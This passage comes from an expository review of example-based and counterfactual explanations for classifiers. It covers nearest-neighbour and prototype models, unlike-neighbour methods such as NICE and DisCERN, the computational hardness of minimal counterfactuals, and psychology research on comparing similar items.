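The linear rule holds only if the classifier measures the distance to every centre in the same way. Some of the classifiers that Artelt and Hammer study learn a separate distance for each class or prototype, so the quadratic terms no longer cancel. Suppose the distance to $B$ counted feature 3 at half weight. The squared distance from $x$ to $B$ would fall from 21 to 13, and $x$ would get the label B because of a feature on which the centres agree. Finding the smallest change is also much harder for these classifiers, so Artelt and Hammer use approximate solutions. A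 user who saw only the centres could not tell which kind of distance the classifier used.

A nearest-neighbour classifier has no centres, but its examples also don't show which changes would alter a label. In an example from *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*, a classifier of black-and-white images of handwritten fours and nines labels a test image "4" because the nearest training image is a four. Changing 13 of the 784 pixels would change the label to "9", and those pixels correspond to key differences in the shape of the digits. The nearest four does not show which pixels they are, and finding them takes a separate computation. For distances that count differing pixels, even deciding whether a counterfactual exists within a given distance is NP-complete, meaning that no known algorithm solves it efficiently in every case. In practice, solvers took under two minutes on datasets with hundreds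 of features and thousands of samples. The digit example supports the paper's view that it is overly simplistic to regard nearest-neighbour classifiers as self-explanatory.

### When the classifier follows a different rule

A designer must choose a distance measure to retrieve neighbours for a neural network. The network may classify inputs by a quite different rule, even where its labels match the neighbours' labels.

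Suppose a network takes the three features of the worked example as input and gives the label A whenever feature 1 is above 1. It gives the same labels as the nearest-centre classifier on $x$, $A$ and $B$, so the retrieved centre looks like a good explanation. But the change $(-0.5,+0.5,0)$ does not reach the network's boundary, because feature 1 is still 1.5 and feature 2 has no effect. A user who worked out the counterfactual from the centres would get the wrong one.

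Even the labels do not always agree, and how often they do depends on the layer searched. In Yadav and Chaudhuri's layer-by-layer comparison, the nearest neighbour in the last layer of the CIFAR-10 network had a different label from the test image in about one case in eight. In the first layer, the labels agreed for only 32.8% of the images, compared with 96.2% in the first layer for the simpler MNIST digits.

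Hanawa and colleagues compared 14 measures of similarity on three tests. The first ranks the training samples by similarity to the query sample, once with the trained network and once with one that has random weights. If the two rankings are nearly the same, the measure largely ignores what the network has learned. The second checks whether the most similar sample has the label the network gave the query. The third randomly merges the original classes into two artificial ones, so that cats and frogs might share a label, and checks whether the most similar sample comes from the same original class as the query. The table shows five of the measures.

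| Measure of similarity | Depends on the trained network | Same label | Same original class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance, input | No | 0.615 | 0.644 |
| Straight-line distance, all hidden layers | No | 0.848 | 0.691 |
| Straight-line distance, last hidden layer | Yes | 0.880 | 0.631 |
| Influence function | Yes | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Angle between loss gradients | Yes | 0.996 | 0.753 |

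Distances between inputs were bound to fail the first test, but a distance over all hidden layers failed too, which is more surprising. Hanawa and colleagues recommend the last measure in the table, which compares the two samples' gradients, or how each sample would change the network's parameters in training. A gradient depends on both the sample's label and its content, which probably helps the measure find samples with the same label. Even so, about a quarter of its examples in the third test came from a different original class. It would be odd to explain the classification of a cat with a frog, even if both have the same artificial label.

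Hanawa and colleagues present these tests as minimal requirements, and a measure could pass them all without giving the user any information about the boundary. Most networks compute each label's score as a weighted sum of the values in the last hidden layer. The difference between two labels' scores then depends on a single direction in that layer, as it does with two centres. A distance, however, counts differences in every direction, including those that have no effect on either score.

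The networks in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (Snell, Swersky and Zemel, 2017) do classify by distance to centres in latent space. They average the latent vectors of a few examples per class and give a new input the label of the closest average. With squared Euclidean distances, this is a linear classifier in latent space, by the same cancellation as above. The retrieval distance then matches the classifier's rule exactly. But the rule is linear in the latent vector $g(x)$, not in the photograph, and the coordinates of $g(x)$ have no names a user would recognise. Kauffmann and colleagues deal with a similar case by tracing the score back through the network to produce a heatmap of the pixels that contributed to it.

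### Dodge's case against case-based explanation

Dodge (2022), in *Position*, argues that explaining a classifier with similar cases is a bad idea unless it works like a nearest-neighbour classifier. Dodge says an explanation can draw on the decision boundary, the query sample and the training data. Case-based explanation relates the query sample to the training data and uses essentially nothing about the boundary. The boundary also affects what a distance means, because a move of a given length may change the label near the boundary but never does far from it.

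Missing features make distances even less reliable. An insurer's records may contain a customer's mileage but not their drinking habits. Adding them could change which past customer is most similar, so the "similar case" depends partly on what the insurer recorded.

Dodge also objects that the training cases can contradict the label they are supposed to support. In an earlier study, Dodge and colleagues explained predictions about reoffending by counting the people in the training data with identical features and reporting how many had reoffended. For 16% of the test cases, fewer than half of these people had the predicted label.

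A more practical objection is that showing similar cases requires access to the training data and permission to disclose it, which is a problem when the records are private. People also rated case-based explanations the least fair of four styles in two studies that Dodge cites. But those studies concerned decisions about people, who may reasonably resent being judged by what others did. The result may not carry over to classifying birds, and the participants in Hüllermeier's imagined journal ranking might react differently again.

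Hüllermeier offers a partial defence of example-based explanations. Most learning methods are more likely to give two similar inputs the same label than different ones, so neighbours can serve as a rough stand-in for another classifier. This seems to support the claim that inputs like this one usually get this label. The argument is weakest near the boundary, where similar inputs get different labels, and a user with a plausible foil in mind is often asking about such an input.

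Dodge's exception for nearest-neighbour classifiers also needs qualifying. The centre in the worked example was faithful to the classifier but didn't answer "why not B?". Dodge does note that some of the other criticisms may apply to nearest-neighbour classifiers too.

One alternative Dodge favours is to change one feature at a time and report when the label changes. In the worked example, this would correctly pick out features 1 and 2 and leave out feature 3. This method at least searches for the decision boundary, though it can miss a counterfactual that requires two features to change together.

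### Prototype networks and the missing respect

ProtoPNet and similar models avoid this mismatch, because comparing an image with prototypes is part of how they classify it. In *This Looks Like Those*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023) describe a standard version for 200 bird species, with ten prototypes per species. The model computes each similarity score from the latent-space distance between a prototype and the closest patch of the photograph.

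Such a network therefore also has a list of scores for "hairy woodpecker", which a designer could show next to the list for "downy woodpecker". This is more than a neighbour search provides. The user could see, for instance, that the patch around the bill matched a downy prototype better than any hairy one.

But each score still comes from a distance that combines everything the latent vectors encode about a patch. The display pairs a patch of the photograph with a patch of a training image, but doesn't show in what way they are alike. Ma and colleagues give the user's question as "is it comparing the color or the shape?" In one of their examples, a related network called ProtoPool matched the head of a brown thrasher to the blue head of a barn swallow. The match contributed to a correct label, but it's hard to see what the two heads have in common.

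### Can several examples reveal the shared feature?

Showing the user more examples could make a prototype's meaning clearer. If five patches match the same prototype and differ in colour but not in shape, the prototype is probably about shape. Ma and colleagues use this idea in ProtoConcepts, which replaces each prototype, normally a single point in latent space, with a ball that contains patches from several training images. Every patch inside the ball gets the same similarity score, so any of them can illustrate the prototype. Training pushes each ball to include several patches but keeps it small, so that the patches have something specific in common. The method had little effect on accuracy. With one type of network, ProtoPNet labelled 80.1% of the bird images correctly, and the modified version 80.7%.

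One of their comparisons shows how a single example can mislead. ProtoPNet matched the throat of a male ruby-throated hummingbird to a training patch with a red throat, which suggests that the network had found the feature that distinguishes males from females. The several patches that ProtoConcepts showed for a similar match suggest that its prototype covers something broader, namely the grey head and the transition to the body, with either red or grey on the throat. (The two prototypes belong to separately trained networks, so this does not prove that ProtoPNet's prototype was equally broad.)

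Ma and colleagues also tested ProtoConcepts on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. For each of ten randomly chosen test images, participants saw the strongest prototypes for the network's two most probable labels, without the probabilities, and had to choose the label that the network had predicted. They were right 62.1% of the time with ProtoConcepts and 51.5% of the time with ProtoPNet, a statistically significant difference ($p=0.003$). The ProtoPNet group's accuracy was consistent with guessing.

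This is decent evidence that several examples are more useful than one, but weaker evidence that people identified the shared feature, since they only had to choose between two labels. They were still wrong almost four times in ten, and ten images is a small sample for a claim about birds in general. The study also supplied the foil by showing prototypes for both labels, so it does not test whether more examples of the given label would answer "why not?". Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not state what a prototype means and leaves users to infer it from what they see.

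There is also a logical limit to what more examples with the same label can show. Ten photographs of downy woodpeckers can rule out the branch, the season and the lighting, because these vary. But all ten birds share the plumage and the short bill, and only a comparison with hairy woodpeckers can show which of the two separates the species.

Hüllermeier's own proposal includes cases with the other label. Suppose journal $a$ is rated A and journal $b$ is rated B, and the only difference between them is that $a$ publishes 100 more articles a year. Journal $c$ is rated A, and the manager's journal differs from $c$ in about the same way as $b$ differs from $a$. The manager can infer that publishing 100 more or 100 fewer articles a year may change the rating. Three cases can point to a feature and an amount, which a single neighbour cannot. The three cases also don't need to be close to the manager's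 journal, and there are more options to choose from because a dataset contains far more triples than single samples.

The inference is only suggestive, because the same difference can change the label for one input but not for another. In the worked example, lowering feature 1 by 1.5 changes the label of $x$, but the same change to an input at centre $A$ does not change its label. Hüllermeier calls the evidence for the approach anecdotal and leaves a user study for later work. Photographs would be a harder test than journals, since a training set is unlikely to contain two birds that differ only in bill length.

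## Is it enough to show the nearest example of the other class?

A designer could meet several of these objections by showing the woodpecker user the nearest unlike neighbour, the stored photograph with a different label that is closest to theirs. If the user names a foil, such as the hairy woodpecker, the program can search only photographs with that label, even if one of a third species is closer. The user then sees an example of the foil, which a same-label neighbour does not provide.

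### The case for the unlike neighbour

Keane and Smyth (2020), in *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them*, make the case with an imaginary app that predicts whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app predicts that an 80 kg man who drank six units in an hour on an empty stomach is over the limit. A similar example with the same label would be a man like him who was also over the limit. The unlike neighbour is a man of the same weight who took an hour and a half to drink the same amount on an empty stomach and was under the limit.

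The two men's records differ only in time, so the user can see that the time explains the different classifications. The second man's record is also what the first man's would be if he had taken half an hour longer. Comparing the two cases therefore answers the same question as changing one of them, which it usually doesn't.

The neighbour is also real. The usual alternative is to start from the query sample and search for new feature values that change the output. In a widely used version by Wachter and colleagues, a program looks for the input $x'$ that minimises

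$$\lambda\,\big(f(x')-y'\big)^2+\sum_j \frac{|q_j-x'_j|}{\mathrm{MAD}_j},$$

where $f$ is the classifier's output, $y'$ the desired output, and $\mathrm{MAD}_j$ a measure of how much feature $j$ normally varies. The first term rewards reaching the desired output, the second rewards staying close to the query sample $q$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Nothing in the formula requires $x'$ to make sense. Keane and Smyth mention advice to earn a million dollars to get a loan. The same two researchers, Smyth and Keane (2021), in *A Few Good Counterfactuals*, add the example of a house that needs 2.32 bedrooms to sell for more. A stored sample has values that somebody actually recorded, in a combination that actually occurred.

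Finally, the neighbour is cheap to find. Brughmans, Leyman and Martens (2022), in *NICE*, compared ten methods on 40 datasets. With a neural network as the classifier, retrieving an unlike neighbour took 3.7 milliseconds on average and never failed. Two methods based on formulas like the one above took about 19 seconds and 131 seconds, and found nothing for more than a fifth of the query samples. (They would have been faster with access to the network's gradients, which the comparison withheld from every method.)

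A designer who can show only one extra example should probably show the nearest one from the other class. But the drinking example works so well because the two men differ in only one feature.

### How it can mislead

Keane and Smyth also describe a worse neighbour for the same man, a woman who was under the limit. She weighs 80 kg too, but she drank 6.5 units over three hours after a full meal. Because they differ in four features, the man cannot tell whether the time, the meal or her sex mattered most, and the extra half unit presumably brought her closer to the limit. Lipton left this problem of several differences open, and it arises even though the neighbour is real and has the right label.

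A neighbour may also lie well inside the other class, because the stored examples may not include one near the decision boundary. Suppose the tool would have answered "hairy woodpecker" if the bill were 10% longer, but the bird in the nearest hairy woodpecker photograph has a bill twice as long. The user learns that a difference of this size is enough, but not that a much smaller one would be. If the classifier itself gives the neighbour the foil label, the distance to it is only an upper limit on the smallest change that works.

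The nearest example of the other class may also be mislabelled. Suppose a volunteer has filed some photographs of downy woodpeckers under "hairy woodpecker", and the query is a photograph of a downy woodpecker. The mislabelled photographs are likely to be closer to the query than any photograph of a real hairy woodpecker. A search for the closest photograph labelled "hairy" therefore tends to pick out the errors, even if they are rare in the dataset. The user would then look for the difference between the species by comparing two downy woodpeckers.

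The classifier's mistakes can have the same effect if the search uses predicted labels. If it uses recorded labels, it may return a bird that the classifier labels downy, and that example would not even show that the predicted label can change. A sensible precaution is to accept only samples whose recorded and predicted labels agree, as Brughmans and colleagues do. The What-If Tool, an interactive program they compared, does not require this.

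They tested both searches by training a neural network and a random forest (an ensemble of decision trees) on the same data and checking how often a counterfactual for one also worked for the other. Neighbours chosen for the neural network also worked for the random forest 94.3% of the time with the precaution and 85.6% of the time with the What-If Tool. For neighbours chosen for the random forest, the rates were much closer, at 80.9% and 78.7%. The two searches also scale the features differently, so the precaution may not account for the whole gap.

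### How often do two samples differ in only one or two features?

Keane and Smyth call a counterfactual good if it differs from the query sample in at most two features. Other researchers justify such limits by pointing to the small capacity of working memory. Keane and Smyth prefer evidence that people learn unfamiliar categories more easily when the items differ in one feature at a time. They acknowledge that no study had tested the limit on explanations of classifiers, so the choice of two is largely a reasonable guess.

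They then counted how many good counterfactuals 20 widely used datasets contain. In each dataset, they compared every pair of samples with different labels and recorded how many features differed. In 17 of the datasets, the share of pairs with one or two differences was 0% to the precision they report. It was 0.3% in two others and 1.5% in the last, a dataset on blood alcohol. Most pairs differed in more than five features. Even in the iris dataset, which has only four features, 91% of the pairs differed in all four.

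These figures make the shortage look somewhat worse than it is. The comparison required exact matches, so incomes of $32,000 and $32,001 would count as different. More importantly, a query sample needs only one good partner, however many bad ones there are. The blood alcohol data contain 9,291 samples and about 19 million pairs with different labels, so 1.5% is still roughly 285,000 good pairs, or about 60 per sample on average. (Some samples may have most of them and others none.)

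The share of samples that have at least one good partner is therefore more informative. When nearly equal values were counted as equal, this share was just over 20% in a dataset on abalone, a kind of shellfish, and 4% in one on liver disease. It averaged about 11% across the five datasets Keane and Smyth used for their next experiment. So even by this fairer measure, roughly nine in ten people who asked "why not?" would get a neighbour with three or more differences. Counting differences is not much use for photographs, which differ in nearly every pixel.

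### Borrowing a good pair from a similar case

If the query sample has no good partner, a similar sample may have one. Keane and Smyth use such pairs as templates. Suppose a second man, who weighs 78 kg and has drunk slightly more than the first, is also over the limit, and no stored sample differs from his record in fewer than three features. The method works as follows:

1. Collect all pairs of stored samples that have different labels and differ in at most two features.
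2. Find the pair whose first member is most similar to the query sample. Here it is the pair of men who differ only in drinking time.
3. Copy the query sample, but replace the feature that differs within the pair with the second member's value. The new record describes a 78 kg man who drank over an hour and a half.
4. Ask the classifier for the label of the new record. If it is "under", the record is a good counterfactual.
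5. If it is still "over", go through stored samples labelled "under", starting with those closest to the query sample, and try their drinking times until the label changes or no samples are left.

The pair shows which features to change, and the values come from real samples. In the experiment, the first four steps raised the share of query samples with a good counterfactual from about 11% to just over 40%, and the fifth raised it to just under 94%. On a wine dataset, the share rose from 6% to almost 90% using 559 pairs.

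The borrowed changes were not always small. After the first four steps, the distance from the query sample to its counterfactual averaged about 1.2 times the distance within the existing good pairs, and about 1.55 times for the liver data. The fifth step lowered the average to about 1.1. When both stages produced a counterfactual and the program kept the closer one, the distance was smaller than in the existing pairs in all five datasets. Keane and Smyth did not test the explanations on people, so they use distance as a stand-in for usefulness.

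In the follow-up, Smyth and Keane draw on several nearby pairs instead of one and make the check in step 4 stricter. The 2020 method accepts any change of label, so a user who asked about a hairy woodpecker might get a counterfactual labelled "robin". The newer method requires the new record to have the same label as the sample that supplied its values. It can then keep to the user's foil by using only pairs that contain that foil.

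On ten datasets, the newer method found a good counterfactual for more than 80% of the query samples in every dataset, provided it used enough pairs. On average, its coverage was almost twice that of the older method. Since coverage cannot exceed 100%, the older method must have done far worse here than in its first test, where it covered 94% of cases. The stricter check, the different datasets and a limit on the number of stored pairs may all have contributed. Brughmans and colleagues, who wrote their own version of the 2020 method, also found lower coverage, at 62.7% for neural networks and 48.3% for random forests. The 94% figure is probably specific to the five datasets used in the first test.

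### Copying features until the label changes

NICE, the algorithm that Brughmans and colleagues propose, starts from the unlike neighbour and removes the differences that the label does not need. It works on tables of data with numbers and categories, and requires nothing from the classifier except its outputs:

1. Find the closest training sample that the classifier labels correctly and that has a different label from the query sample.
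2. List the features on which the two samples differ.
3. For each listed feature, make a copy of the query sample in which only that feature has the neighbour's value.
4. Give each copy a score and keep the best one. In the simplest version, the best copy is the one whose output moves furthest towards the other label.
5. If the label of that copy has changed, stop and report it. Otherwise take the feature off the list and repeat steps 3 and 4, starting from the copy.

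In an example from the paper, the query sample and its neighbour have six features and differ in the second, third and fifth. The algorithm first tries each of the three changes alone and keeps the change to the fifth feature, but the label stays the same. It then tries adding the change to either the second or the third feature, and adding the second changes the label. The result differs from the query sample in two features, rather than the neighbour's three.

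The procedure always succeeds, because copying every feature on the list produces the neighbour itself, which was chosen to have a different label. It is also fast, needing at most $m+(m-1)+\dots+1=m(m+1)/2$ trial predictions when $m$ features differ, whereas checking every combination of features would take up to $2^m-1$.

The saving can lead to unnecessary changes, because the algorithm never reconsiders a feature it has copied. Suppose a score starts at 0 and the label changes when it reaches 6. Copying feature 1 adds 3 points and copying feature 2 or 3 alone adds 2, but copying features 2 and 3 together adds 6. NICE copies feature 1 first because it has the largest effect alone. Copying one more feature brings the score only to 5, so NICE has to copy both of the others. The result changes three features, although changing features 2 and 3 would have been enough.

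NICE also copies whole values. In another example from the paper, a bank refuses a loan to a 39-year-old who earns $32,000 and would have approved it at $40,000. If the unlike neighbour earns $55,000, NICE reports $55,000. The applicant learns correctly that income is what matters, but overestimates how much more is needed.

*DisCERN* (Wiratunga, Wijekoon and colleagues, 2021) also copies values from the unlike neighbour, but in a predetermined order, until the query sample's label changes. The order comes from LIME or SHAP, two common methods that estimate how much each feature contributed to a classifier's output. One version ranks features by their contribution to the query sample's label, and the other by their contribution to the neighbour's label.

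The first ranking is an answer to "why this label?", so a feature such as black-and-white plumage could come top. But the program skips any feature that has the same value in both samples, so plumage would drop out if the neighbour were a hairy woodpecker. Filtering out shared features turns an answer to "why this label?" into a candidate answer to the counterfactual question. This filtering matters most when there are many features. One dataset in the paper records how often each of 74 students opened 95 online course materials, and two students with different grades could easily differ in dozens of these counts.

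### What NICE gains and loses

Brughmans and colleagues tested three versions of NICE. One scores the copies by how few changes they contain, one by how short the distance is, and one by plausibility. To measure plausibility, they trained a second network to compress and reconstruct the training samples. If it reconstructs a new record badly, the record is probably unlike the training data. They explained 200 test samples from each of the 40 datasets with each of ten methods, for both a neural network and a random forest, for a total of 160,000 attempts.

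The table gives results for the neural networks. The last three columns show each method's average rank among the ten methods, where 1 is best. A method that found no counterfactual for a sample got the worst rank for that sample.

| Method | Found a counterfactual | Average time | Few changes | Short distance | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlike neighbour, unchanged | 100% | 3.7 ms | 5.17 | 5.10 | 3.10 |
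| NICE, fewest changes | 100% | 14.8 ms | 1.42 | 1.86 | 4.07 |
| NICE, shortest distance | 100% | 20 ms | 1.67 | 1.72 | 4.15 |
| NICE, most plausible | 100% | 81.3 ms | 3.33 | 3.48 | 3.27 |
| Keane and Smyth's method | 62.7% | 26.2 ms | 4.39 | 5.34 | 6.66 |

The unchanged neighbour was among the most plausible explanations but did poorly on the number of changes and on distance. Copying only some of its features largely fixed both problems and took about 11 milliseconds longer. Results for the random forests were similar. Keane and Smyth's method never changes more than two features, but it gets the worst rank whenever it fails, so it looks worse here than it would on only the cases it can handle. Because the table gives only ranks, it does not show how many fewer features a user would have to change.

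NICE produces a hybrid, with some values from the query sample and the rest from the neighbour. Usually no such record exists in the dataset, so we can no longer argue that the example must be plausible because it really happened. Its values are all real, but they may not occur together. Suppose a 23-year-old applicant's unlike neighbour is 55 and has worked for 30 years. If copying only the years of work changes the label, the counterfactual is a 23-year-old with 30 years of experience. Keane and Smyth's borrowed pairs can produce the same kind of mismatch.

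The hybrids were also less likely to work for another classifier. With the version of NICE designed to make few changes, 68.3% of the counterfactuals for the neural network also worked for the random forest, compared with 94.3% for the unchanged neighbour. The differences that NICE removes were unnecessary for the first classifier, but they seem to have provided a safety margin. This matters more to a loan applicant, whose bank may have replaced its model by the time they apply again, than to the woodpecker user, who wants to know about the tool that labelled the photograph.

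The best evidence for the unlike neighbour therefore supports using it as a starting point. The search supplies the foil and realistic values, but answering "why not?" also requires testing which differences change the label, and this takes the explanation beyond the stored examples.

### The nearest unlike sample may point the wrong way

NICE and DisCERN both assume that the closest sample with another label is a good place to start. This can fail even in two dimensions. Consider a 1-nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest stored sample. The query sample is $x=(0,0)$, and there are three stored samples:

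| Sample | Label | Distance from $x$ | Move needed to enter its region |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a=(0,\,2.8)$ | A | 2.8 | 0 |
| $b_1=(0,\,3)$ | B | 3 | 2.9 |
| $b_2=(3.2,\,0)$ | B | 3.2 | 0.28 |

The closest sample is $a$, so $x$ gets the label A, and $b_1$ is the nearest unlike neighbour. To get the label B, $x$ has to move until one of the B samples is closer than $a$. The boundary between $a$ and a B sample $b$ is the line of points equally far from both, and the distance from $x$ to that line is

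$$\frac{\lVert x-b\rVert^2-\lVert x-a\rVert^2}{2\,\lVert a-b\rVert}.$$

For $b_1$ this gives $(9-7.84)/(2\times 0.2)=2.9$, and for $b_2$ it gives $(10.24-7.84)/(2\times 4.25)\approx 0.28$. So $b_2$ requires about a tenth of the change that $b_1$ does, even though it is slightly farther away.

The denominator explains why. Sample $b_1$ lies just behind $a$ as seen from $x$, so $x$ has to move slightly past $a$ before it is closer to $b_1$ than to $a$. Sample $b_2$ lies in a different direction, with no A sample between it and $x$. The search for the nearest unlike neighbour uses only the distances from $x$ to the B samples, not the positions of the A samples.

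The neighbour also suggests the wrong change. It differs from $x$ in only one feature, so it would count as a good counterfactual by Keane and Smyth's definition, and a user would conclude that feature 2 has to rise from 0 to 3. NICE would report the same change. But the smallest change raises feature 1 slightly and lowers feature 2, leading to about $(0.21,-0.19)$. Raising feature 1 alone by 0.375 or lowering feature 2 alone by about 0.43 would also work.

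Starting from several unlike neighbours instead of one would help here, particularly if the program then moved from $x$ towards each of them and stopped at the first change of label. It would stop after a step of 0.375 towards $b_2$, which is slightly larger than the smallest possible change. How often real data contain cases like this one probably depends on how much the classes overlap.

### Finding the smallest change exactly

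For nearest-neighbour classifiers, a program can compute the smallest change instead of estimating it from one neighbour. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* uses this approach to find the 13 pixels that turn the handwritten four into a nine. After those pixels change, the closest training image is a nine, but not necessarily the nine that was closest to the original image.

The difficulty of the computation depends on how distance is measured. With straight-line distance, the boundary between any two samples is flat, as it was between the two centres in the nearest-centre classifier. The region in which a given B sample is closer than every A sample therefore has flat sides, and standard methods quickly find the point in it closest to the query sample. The program repeats this for each B sample and keeps the shortest move. The total time is polynomial, which means it grows no faster than a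 fixed power of the size of the data.

If distance is instead the sum of the absolute differences in each feature, deciding whether any counterfactual lies within a given distance is NP-complete, even with only two stored samples, one for each label. The proof uses the knapsack problem, in which the task is to choose items of enough total value without exceeding a weight limit. Suppose that in some feature the query sample is at 0, the A sample at 9.5 and the B sample at 10. Moving the query from 0 to 9.5 brings it closer to both samples by the same amount. Only the last half unit brings it closer to B without also bringing it closer to A. Each feature is therefore like an item that has to go into the knapsack whole or not at all, with the length of the move as its weight and the gain for B as its value. With straight-line distance, every small step towards the boundary helps.

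The problem is also NP-complete for black-and-white images, where the natural distance is the number of differing pixels. Both results hold for every odd number $k$ of neighbours that vote on the label.

The size of $k$ also matters for straight-line distance. With $k=1$ and 500 samples of each label, the program has to check 500 regions, one for each B sample. With $k=3$, two B samples have to be among the three closest, so the program has to check every pair of B samples with every A sample that might be the third, which makes about 62 million combinations. With $k=5$ there are about 2.6 trillion. For any fixed $k$ the time is still polynomial in the size of the data, but $k$ appears in the exponent. The paper shows that this dependence on $k$ is unavoidable under widely believed assumptions, and that the problem becomes NP-complete if $k$ can be any number.

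### Why hardness in theory need not mean failure in practice

An NP-completeness result concerns the worst case, which includes datasets constructed to encode a difficult knapsack problem. It does not imply that datasets of handwritten digits or loan records are difficult. A program called a solver can often discard large groups of candidates at once because none of them could beat the best one found so far.

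*Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* tries this for black-and-white images in two ways. One translates the task into logical conditions. A changed image is closer to a given nine than to a given four exactly when it agrees with the nine on more than half of the pixels where the two differ. Pixels on which the four and the nine agree don't matter, as with the feature that both centres shared in the nearest-centre example. The program writes one such condition for every pair of a four and a nine, so 500 of each would give 250,000 conditions. A solver then looks for an image that meets the conditions for at least one nine while changing as few pixels as possible. The other approach, a general optimisation program, handled larger problems, but it ran on eight processor threads while the logical solver used one.

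The experiments ran on a 2020 laptop. The paper claims in its introduction that thousands of samples take under two minutes, but concludes more cautiously in its experimental section that the methods are practical for hundreds of features and up to a thousand samples. That is enough for many tabular datasets but far fewer than the 60,000 training images in MNIST. All the tests used $k=1$, and those that counted differing pixels used random data, which may be easier or harder than real images.

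When $k=1$, it is also simple to respect the user's foil. The program can treat "hairy woodpecker" as one label and merge all the other species into a second, so the smallest change must end in a hairy woodpecker's region. With three or more voting neighbours, merging the labels no longer works because several species can split the vote. It is an open question whether a fast method exists for many labels in that case, even with straight-line distance.

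Users rarely need the smallest possible change. An optimisation solver that runs out of time can often return the best image found so far, and anyone can check that image by running the classifier on it once. If the image changes 14 pixels when 13 would be enough, it is still a correct counterfactual and is likely to show much the same difference between a four and a nine.

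## What makes a difference between two examples meaningful and relevant?

Retrieving a photograph of a hairy woodpecker, or changing the user's photograph until the label flips, gives the user two images to compare but doesn't state how they differ. A list of every pixel that changed would be complete and correct, but no user could use it. A useful difference has to meet six requirements. The table shows, for each requirement, an answer to "why not hairy woodpecker?" that fails it.

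| Requirement | An answer that fails it | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Features that a person recognises | "Unit 212 in the last layer was 0.4 too low" | The user cannot connect the answer with anything in the picture |
| Matches between corresponding parts | "This bird has a black bill and that one has a white belly" | The same contrast exists within a single woodpecker |
| Relevance to this classifier's choice between these two labels | "The other photograph is brighter" | The difference is real but had no effect on the choice |
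| Few changes | A list of forty differences, with the bill among them | The user cannot tell which ones to look at |
| A plausible result | "The bill would have to be as long as the bird" | No such bird exists, so the answer doesn't help with real ones |
| A check that the change flips the label | "The bill is too short", when lengthening it leaves the label as it was | The answer is true of woodpeckers but not of the classifier |

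An answer is easier to understand when it lists only a few differences, describes them using recognisable features, and compares matching parts. The differences should also be relevant to the classifier's decision, checked against the classifier, and plausible for real birds.

The relevance requirement is still needed alongside the check. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) describes a woman whose loan application fails. Two changed versions of her application would succeed, and they are identical except that the second also changes her gender to male. Both versions pass the check because both flip the label, but an applicant who saw only the second would think that her gender had counted against her, even though the model ignores gender.

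Undoing the changes one at a time shows which ones are unnecessary for approval. If the model still approves the application after the gender is changed back to female, the explanation should leave gender out. The program has to retest the remaining changes after each removal, because two changes may each be enough to flip the label, and undoing both would bring back the refusal.

### People find differences more easily between similar things

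Gentner and Markman (1994), in *Structural Alignment in Comparison*, predicted that differences are easier to find between similar things than between things with little in common. On their account, people compare two things by first lining up the parts that play the same role in each. This yields what the two have in common and also their alignable differences, which are differences between corresponding parts. "A hotel is expensive; a motel is cheap" is an alignable difference because both have a price. "You read a magazine, but you do not read a kitten" is a nonalignable difference because nothing about the kitten corresponds to being read. Similar things have more corresponding parts, so they should also have more alignable differences.

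In the first experiment, 32 psychology students got a sheet with 40 pairs of words. Half the pairs were similar, such as "kitten" and "cat", and half were dissimilar, such as "kitten" and "newspaper". Other students had rated the pairs on a nine-point similarity scale, giving the similar pairs 7.00 on average and the dissimilar ones 1.67. The students had five minutes to write down one difference for as many pairs as they could, starting with the easiest. They listed differences for about twice as many similar pairs as dissimilar ones.

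The similar pairs may simply have caught participants' attention, so in the second experiment 24 students saw only similar pairs and another 24 saw only dissimilar pairs. The advantage shrank to about a third of its earlier size but remained statistically significant.

| Experiment | Pairs | Alignable differences | Nonalignable differences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Similar | 8.97 | 2.47 | 11.44 |
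| 1 | Dissimilar | 3.88 | 2.00 | 5.88 |
| 2 | Similar | 15.63 | 2.79 | 18.42 |
| 2 | Dissimilar | 11.54 | 2.25 | 13.79 |

Nearly all of the advantage came from alignable differences, and the small gaps in nonalignable differences were not significant. The students also gave more specific answers for similar pairs. In the first experiment, 42% of the differences for dissimilar pairs concerned what the things are for, and another 23% concerned their category. For similar pairs, the students often mentioned parts, size, location or power source.

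*Splitting the Differences* (Markman and Gentner, 1993) suggests that similarity mainly affects which differences people notice, and how quickly. Students had up to a minute per pair to list as many differences as possible. They listed more alignable differences for similar pairs than for dissimilar ones (4.14 against 3.32) and fewer nonalignable ones (0.62 against 2.07). The total number of differences listed did not differ significantly (4.91 for similar pairs and 5.23 for dissimilar ones).

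These experiments used words for everyday things that the students already knew, whereas the woodpecker user is looking at photographs of birds that are hard to tell apart. Gentner and Markman do cite a similar result for pictures, in which people were more sensitive to mismatches when the two pictures were easy to align. More importantly, any true difference counted as correct, so the results show how easily people find a difference but not whether they find the one that matters.

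### Which neighbour to show

For a "why not?" question, the results support showing a hairy woodpecker that closely resembles the query sample rather than a prototype of the species, which may look quite different. They also suggest that the two birds' parts should line up, so the second bird should face the same way, appear at a similar size and have its bill in view. A photograph taken from behind may be close to the query sample by some measure of distance, but the user can't compare the bills.

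Distance in the last hidden layer is a poor guide to whether two images match in pose and viewpoint. Pose does not help separate the labels, so training probably removes much of the information about it, and two birds facing in opposite directions can be near neighbours. A sensible procedure would be to retrieve the twenty or so hairy woodpeckers closest to the query in that layer, then choose the one whose pose and viewpoint match it best. The two cases would then also have more in common, which is what makes the second case useful in Lipton's account.

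A well-matched pair makes every alignable difference easier to see, including those that the classifier ignores, so the user may settle on the wrong difference sooner. People may also overlook a difference that has no counterpart in the other example. Gentner and Markman describe a study in which people compared two students who had taken one test in common and one separate test each. They consistently gave more weight to the common test. If the classifier relied on a bird feeder that appears in only one of the photographs, a user busy comparing the birds' bills might well miss it.

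### Why subtraction doesn't give a semantic difference

A program could try to skip the human comparison by subtracting one photograph from the other, pixel by pixel. But pixels at the same position may not show the same part of the bird. Suppose an image is a single row of eight pixels, with 1 for dark and 0 for light, and the bill is the run of dark pixels.

| Image | Pixels | Pixels that differ from the query sample |
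|---|---|---|
| Query sample, with a bill of length 2 | 0 0 1 1 0 0 0 0 | |
| Same bill, two pixels to the right | 0 0 0 0 1 1 0 0 | 4 |
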